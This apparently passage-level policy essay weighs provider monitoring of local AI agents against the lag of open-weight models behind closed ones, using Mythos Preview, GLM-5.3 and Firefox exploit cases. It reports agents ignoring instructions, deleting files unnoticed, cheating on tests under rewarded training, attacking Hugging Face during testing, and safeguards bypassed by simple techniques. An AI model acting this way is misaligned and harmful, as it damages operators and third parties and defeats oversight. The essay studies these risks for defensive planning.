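The provider's advantage therefore lies in rare failures, since an operator will soon encounter the common ones without help. In *Wink* (2026), an automatic monitor found misbehaviour in 29% of 42,807 coding-agent runs over five weeks, mostly ignored instructions and failed tool calls. Pooling the runs still helped to compare models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in about 19% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 13%. But even a sample of that size would have only a 35% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

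The provider also has to recognise the 100 cases among 10 million runs. If its monitor catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other runs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged runs are real failures. For half of the flagged runs to be real failures, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 125,000.

Tang and colleagues' study suggests how hard this is. Their first automated pass flagged 29,896 suspected episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. They were also looking for problems that developers had complained about, and a monitor can detect a complaint. If nobody noticed a deletion, the only trace would be an ordinary-looking command.

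Local operators miss the pattern even when they see the failure. If 10,000 of them complete 1,000 runs each, the total is again 10 million, but the same 100 deletions are spread across about 100 people, most of whom see only one missing folder.

Operators could recover some of the provider's advantage by sharing reports. A group of 300 operators with 1,000 runs each would have a 95% chance of encountering the failure at least once. However, their runs would use different quantizations, runners and scaffolds, and a failure caused by one combination may not occur in another.

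A developer can also look for rare failures before publishing the weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so the researchers can forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they test. The method is especially useful for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor them after release. But the tester has to choose which behaviour to look for, and operators may use the model in ways the test queries don't represent.

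### Who can take over the provider's functions

The table shows who could replace a provider in five functions. A cloud host is involved only if the operator rents the machine. A network defender is anyone who protects a network or online service that the agent uses.

| Function | Malicious operator | Operator of a misaligned agent | Cloud host | Network defender | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
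| Prevention | No | Yes, by testing the agent and limiting its permissions | Partly, by checking customers' identities | Partly, by restricting access | Partly, by securing their own systems |
| Detection | No | Yes for common failures, rarely for rare ones | Partly, from unusual computing load or traffic | Partly, from activity on their own network | Only if the harm is noticeable |
| Attribution | No | Yes, from the agent's logs | Yes, to a customer account | Rarely | Rarely |
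| Interruption | No | Yes, after noticing the problem | Yes, by shutting down the machine | Only on their own network | Only on their own systems |
| Correction | No | Yes, for their own agent | No | No | No |

Only the operator's role changes much between misuse and misalignment. Hosts, defenders and victims usually can't tell what the operator intended, and their options are about the same in both cases. But a victim's complaint is much more useful if the operator is well-meaning, because the operator is then likely to act on it.

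**Prevention.** Users can easily disable the filters and monitors that come with the weights, but AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes them as useful against unsophisticated misuse and accidents. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could refuse agents that don't carry an identifier, a label showing that an agent is involved and possibly who runs it. A bank, for example, might require one before an agent can make payments. Agents could avoid this requirement by using the bank's website as a human would, so the bank would also need a way to recognise them.

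Cloud hosts are best placed to notice very large deployments, which use a lot of computing power, but they can't see an agent running on someone's own gaming card. Tse and colleagues propose looking for indirect evidence instead, for example by studying patterns of abuse on comparable closed models and monitoring modified models that people share publicly. This evidence can show that a kind of misuse exists, but it usually won't identify who is responsible.

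Researchers are developing watermarks for model weights and methods for tracing which model another was derived from. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, including quantization and fine-tuning, can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of attribution techniques in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Even a perfect method would identify only the model, which thousands of people may be running. An identifier that names the operator would be more useful to a victim, but a malicious operator has a strong incentive to leave it out. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards might not provide visibility into malicious use.

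**Interruption.** A cloud host can stop an agent whose operator is malicious or asleep, but nobody has that power over hardware the operator owns.

AISI notes that a developer can still slow the spread of a faulty open-weight model by stopping downloads. Existing copies change only if their operators install a corrected version, which a well-meaning operator is much more likely to do than one misusing the model.

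Several of these substitutes would reduce the privacy that leads many people to run agents locally. Chan and colleagues warn that a few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. A monitor that runs on the operator's own machine avoids this problem, but only the operator can act on its warnings.

### When each answer is right

Provider visibility matters more for misuse when malicious operators still depend on hosted models and well-meaning operators can check their agents' work. A programmer with a good set of tests, for example, will probably notice most common failures herself, whereas a fraudster's model provider may be the only party that can link his victims to one another.

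Provider visibility matters more for misaligned agents than for misuse when failures are rare but severe and many people run the same model. The provider must also pool data from those runs, recognise the failures and act on them, and OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach shows that this isn't guaranteed. Visibility into misaligned agents matters even more if operators can't judge the agents' work or if other people bear the harm. Misuse also becomes a weaker reason for provider visibility once local models are good enough for most malicious operators, because a provider can't monitor people who no longer use its service.

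A careless operator intends no harm but never reads the logs. Until someone complains, he is no more likely than a malicious operator to report a problem, so a provider that checks for problems could be just as valuable in his case. But he isn't trying to avoid oversight, so he will probably leave a monitor running if it came with the scaffold, accept automatic updates, and stop the agent when a victim contacts him. Developers of runners and scaffolds could therefore make up for much of the lost visibility among careless operators by choosing better default settings, though a malicious operator would change them.

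## Whether the lag works as a safety buffer and will last

If nobody can watch or stop a local agent, defenders have to prepare for its abilities before it gains them. The lag gives them some time, because dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, whose providers can restrict them. In cybersecurity, that head start has been only a few months, often less time than repairs take. The lag also helps much less against misaligned agents than against misuse.

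### The argument for a buffer

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. That preparation became more urgent in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability that AISI had seen.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the same window an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal to stop dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards. Toner thinks this would fail because the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly.

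Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and less than $4 million after three. A government that wanted to keep the ability from spreading would have to watch more and more organisations, and eventually anyone with a good gaming graphics card.

Controls on AI are usually compared with controls on nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear controls have been enormously costly, but were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, making every large landowner a suspect.

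If the capability will spread anyway, the alternative is to reduce the harm that results. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

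Toner proposes using the buffer to train operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. In her view, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new ability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. She therefore supports some limits on access, but only to gain time.

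### How much of the lag defenders can use

A lag of six months doesn't give defenders six months of safety. They may have to wait for access to the closed model, and they need time to make repairs. Meanwhile, attackers can improve an older open model with scaffolds and fine-tuning. On the other hand, attackers may have to wait until the ability runs on hardware they can get. A simple estimate of the usable time, in months, is

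*U* = *L* + *H* − *A* − *S* − *R*

where *L* is the lag, *H* the hardware delay, *A* the defenders' wait for access, *S* the months that attackers recover with scaffolds and fine-tuning, and *R* the time needed for repairs. The table starts with an illustrative case and changes one input at a time.

| Case | *L* | *H* | *A* | *S* | *R* | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 month |
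| Shorter lag | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 month |
| Attackers have to wait for smaller models | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 months |
| Defenders get access immediately | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 months |
| Attackers have much better scaffolds | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 month |
| Slow repairs | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −5 months |

A negative result means attackers get the ability before defenders finish their repairs. If repairs take five months, a six-month lag leaves defenders a month to spare, while a four-month lag leaves them exposed for a month. Published estimates of the lag disagree by about these two months.

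The hardware delay is close to zero for a group of attackers that can rent or buy a server, but it could be many months for an attacker with one gaming card. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than such a card has. If the model has the same 744 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, 217 GB allows only about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the compressed model may be noticeably weaker than the one in published tests.

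Smaller versions of a model can shorten this delay. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. In *a year to fix security*, the software blogger jyn argues that just about anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and that it will probably be able to find and exploit flaws in real services. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights need about 160 GB. Two of the 128 GB desktops described earlier could hold them for $8,000 to $10,000, so jyn's claim about savings is fair for a committed criminal but not for a casual one.

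The formula treats repairs as a single job that is either finished or not, but many organisations install the same repair at different times. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive it each month. In the illustrative case, defenders have four months for repairs (6 − 1 − 1), and about 6% of the machines are still vulnerable at the end. A four-month lag gives them only two months, which is enough to repair 75% of the machines but leaves 25% vulnerable, four times as many as before.

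Defenders may also face several new abilities at once, which is one of Toner's main worries about fast progress. If a new ability appears every two months and one team needs three months to respond to each, the team will deal with only four of the six that appear in a year, and its backlog will keep growing even if the lag stays the same.

The estimate fits cybersecurity better than biology. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. Some of these would take years, so a lag of a few months could cover only a small part of the work. A forecast made well before any model has the ability would help more.

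### What happened to the head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to create a buffer with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by giving access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's ExploitBench tests. The head start on that kind of task was therefore between four and five months.

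The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of how well defenders used the time, since a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The number of fixes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is better evidence. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a flaw that had been in the browser for 20 years.

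But later research found a weakness in how fixes reach Firefox's users. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive it. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. The attacks also relied on a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, although a better model might succeed.

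A small criminal group could afford this. The result also means that the repair time, *R*, has to include both writing the fix and delivering it to users. Once an attack takes two days to build, even a week's delay between publishing a fix and shipping it leaves users exposed. Epoch advises developers to shorten that delay.

Defenders had some warning of this problem. In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) described how a published fix can lead attackers to the flaw it repairs, and reported that Mythos Preview could already build attacks from Firefox fixes. Epoch got its result with an open-weight model nearly five months later, and even Mozilla, among the best-prepared defenders, had not closed the gap by then.

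### What the buffer does for misalignment

Toner says her argument doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI systems. Societies have long experience adapting when bad actors get dangerous tools, but no experience dealing with machines more capable than people.

The buffer delays misuse because attackers have to wait for a model that nobody controls, but a misaligned closed model can do harm as soon as its developer runs it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so the lag of open-weight models gave Hugging Face no extra time.

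The lag can still help with misaligned local agents if a failure appears in closed models first and open-model developers learn from it. For example, OpenAI found that its agents had mostly sought help with tasks no model had ever solved, and that training had sometimes rewarded successful cheating. Open-model developers who read this can remove impossible tasks and check whether past rewards encouraged cheating before they train their next model.

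That requires the closed developer to notice the failure and publish enough detail for others to use. Open-model developers then have to find out whether their own models fail in the same way. Those models may not, since the Olmo and gpt-oss models in AISI's experiments responded differently to the same training environments. Open-model developers also have to act before releasing the weights, and may have little commercial reason to delay a popular model because of a rare failure in someone else's.

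Even if every developer learns a lesson, the copies people have already downloaded don't change, so the buffer can help only with new releases.

Work done during the buffer on software security, account permissions and backups protects against criminals' agents and also limits the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Fixing a known flaw in a server, for example, makes it harder for either a criminal's agent or an agent trying to cheat on a test to break in. This work does little about an agent that lies to its operator or harasses customers, because such an agent doesn't need to break into anything.

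### Distillation and the Kimi K3 allegation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the lag because it lets a developer use a closed model's answers without repeating all the work behind them. Many developers use it legitimately. The dispute is about companies that collect a rival's outputs on a huge scale, in breach of the rival's terms and regional restrictions.

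In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and that distillation is the core of their strategy rather than a supplement. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

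Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the claim about K3 on social media two months earlier, within days of the model's launch. *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？*, an article in the Japanese technology publication @IT, notes that he gave no source or technical basis. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to this lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

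There is some public evidence. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. In February, Anthropic had said that Moonshot used fake accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese government had previously called such accusations groundless.

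These facts make it plausible that K3 learned from Claude's outputs in some way. They don't show that it learned from Fable 5 specifically, because a model trained on an older Claude's outputs, or on public web pages containing Claude's answers, might also use the name. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If Moonshot first had access to Fable 5 in June, it also could have used the model's answers only in the last few weeks of training.

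Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, though both models still came out after the stated period. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors don't disprove the central accusation, but they are a good reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established.

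It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny share, but examples of good reasoning can have a large effect late in training. The agencies say Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview from the start, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to that model on ExploitBench. If Z.ai had no access to Mythos Preview, keeping it from the public did not prevent Z.ai from reaching similar performance within five months.

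Z.ai attributes the improvement to training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a developer can use a closed model's answers to give its own model a better start and then improve it through practice.

Providers can try to make distillation less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the agencies' suggestions, such as limiting the depth of the model's reasoning or switching suspected accounts to a weaker model without notice. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, this should lengthen the lag. But a provider that wrongly suspects an ordinary customer would secretly give that customer worse answers.

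### Pauses, chips and delayed releases

Closed developers can also shorten the lag by slowing down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released its next Astra model on 17 November. In the meantime, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which matched or beat the September version of Astra on some of Moonshot's tests.

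The effect on the buffer depends on what the pause delays. If a closed model has already shown an ability, pausing its successor doesn't change when open models will match that ability, so defenders have as much time as before. If the pause delays a new ability, an open model might reach it with less warning, or none. The risk is smaller if open developers depend heavily on distilling closed models, because they would have to wait too.

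Withholding a model gives defenders extra time if its developer describes the model's abilities and lets them use it early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the developer keeps the model secret, nobody outside the company can use that time.

Computing power is the clearest obstacle for developers of large open models. Moonshot stopped accepting new users a few days after launching K3 because it lacked capacity, according to The Insider. American export controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, although Kratsios alleges that Moonshot got some anyway and used others in Thailand. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that train leading models. The controls may therefore delay the next powerful open-weight model, but they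 can do little to restrict one that is already public.

Open-model developers can also delay releasing weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the indefinite one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable security models.

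The delay was an unusual concession for an open-model developer, but it added only half a month to the lag, and only the partners could use the model to prepare. It also didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor, and its tests were simulations. Stronger refusals would have added little time anyway, since people with the weights can often train them away.

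Developers can gain more time by keeping a model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, or by removing dangerous training data, as Moonshot did to some extent for K3.1 Pro. But each decision affects only one company's models, and the lag depends on the best open-weight model from anyone. Five cautious developers can't preserve it if a sixth publishes an equally capable model, and more companies are able to do that as training becomes cheaper.

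### Will the gap close, persist or keep resetting?

People who expect the gap to close mostly point to faster progress among open models. If Mozilla's trend lines for time horizons continued, open models would catch up in the second half of 2027, though small changes in the assumed rates would move that date by years. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, pointed instead to distillation campaigns, which he warned "threaten to close the gap" with American companies.

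Yet heavy reliance on distillation is also a reason to expect the gap to persist, because a developer that learns mainly from its rivals' released models will find it hard to pass them. Some open developers may stay behind by choice in risky fields, as Moonshot says it aims to do in cybersecurity. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

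So far, the lag seems to shrink repeatedly as open models catch up, then grow again when stronger closed models are released. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cybersecurity index. If open models had stayed six months behind the old trend, they would have needed about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. The open model GLM-5.3 came close on one benchmark in less than five months. Within a month of GLM-5.3's release, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had put closed models well ahead of it again.

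One benchmark can make the recovery look more complete than it was, and GLM-5.3 still struggled with long simulated attacks. But the pattern matters for planning because defenders need to know how soon an open model will have a particular dangerous ability, and the average lag across many abilities can be far from the lag for that one. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to plan repairs around the shorter estimates, because finishing two months late would do far more harm than finishing two months early.

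### Open models also help defenders

An open release ends the head start that the buffer argument relies on, but it also helps the many defenders who never had one. A small software company without access to a restricted closed model may have to wait until an open model catches up. In the illustrative calculation, its wait for access then grows from one month to six, and its usable time falls from one month to minus four. The open release lets that company use a model of this kind to look for its own flaws for the first time.

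GLM-5.3 gave such companies a cheaper way to search for bugs, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted WIRED report. Z.ai launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that scans collections of code for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders, as GLM-5.2's did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack.

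However, defenders can need more time than attackers. An attacker can succeed with one flaw in a widely used program, while its developer has to find the flaw, fix it without breaking anything and get the update to users. Toner discusses the idea that defenders can always use the newest models against attacks built with older ones. She expects this to partly work in some cases, and treats it as one part of adaptation rather than a reason to rely on restricting access.

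Software developers can scan new code and fix the flaws they find before releasing it, an advantage that attackers can't easily copy. Scanning helps much less with old equipment that no longer receives updates. If a hospital device's manufacturer has closed, for example, the hospital may learn about a flaw on the same day as an attacker and have no way to repair it.
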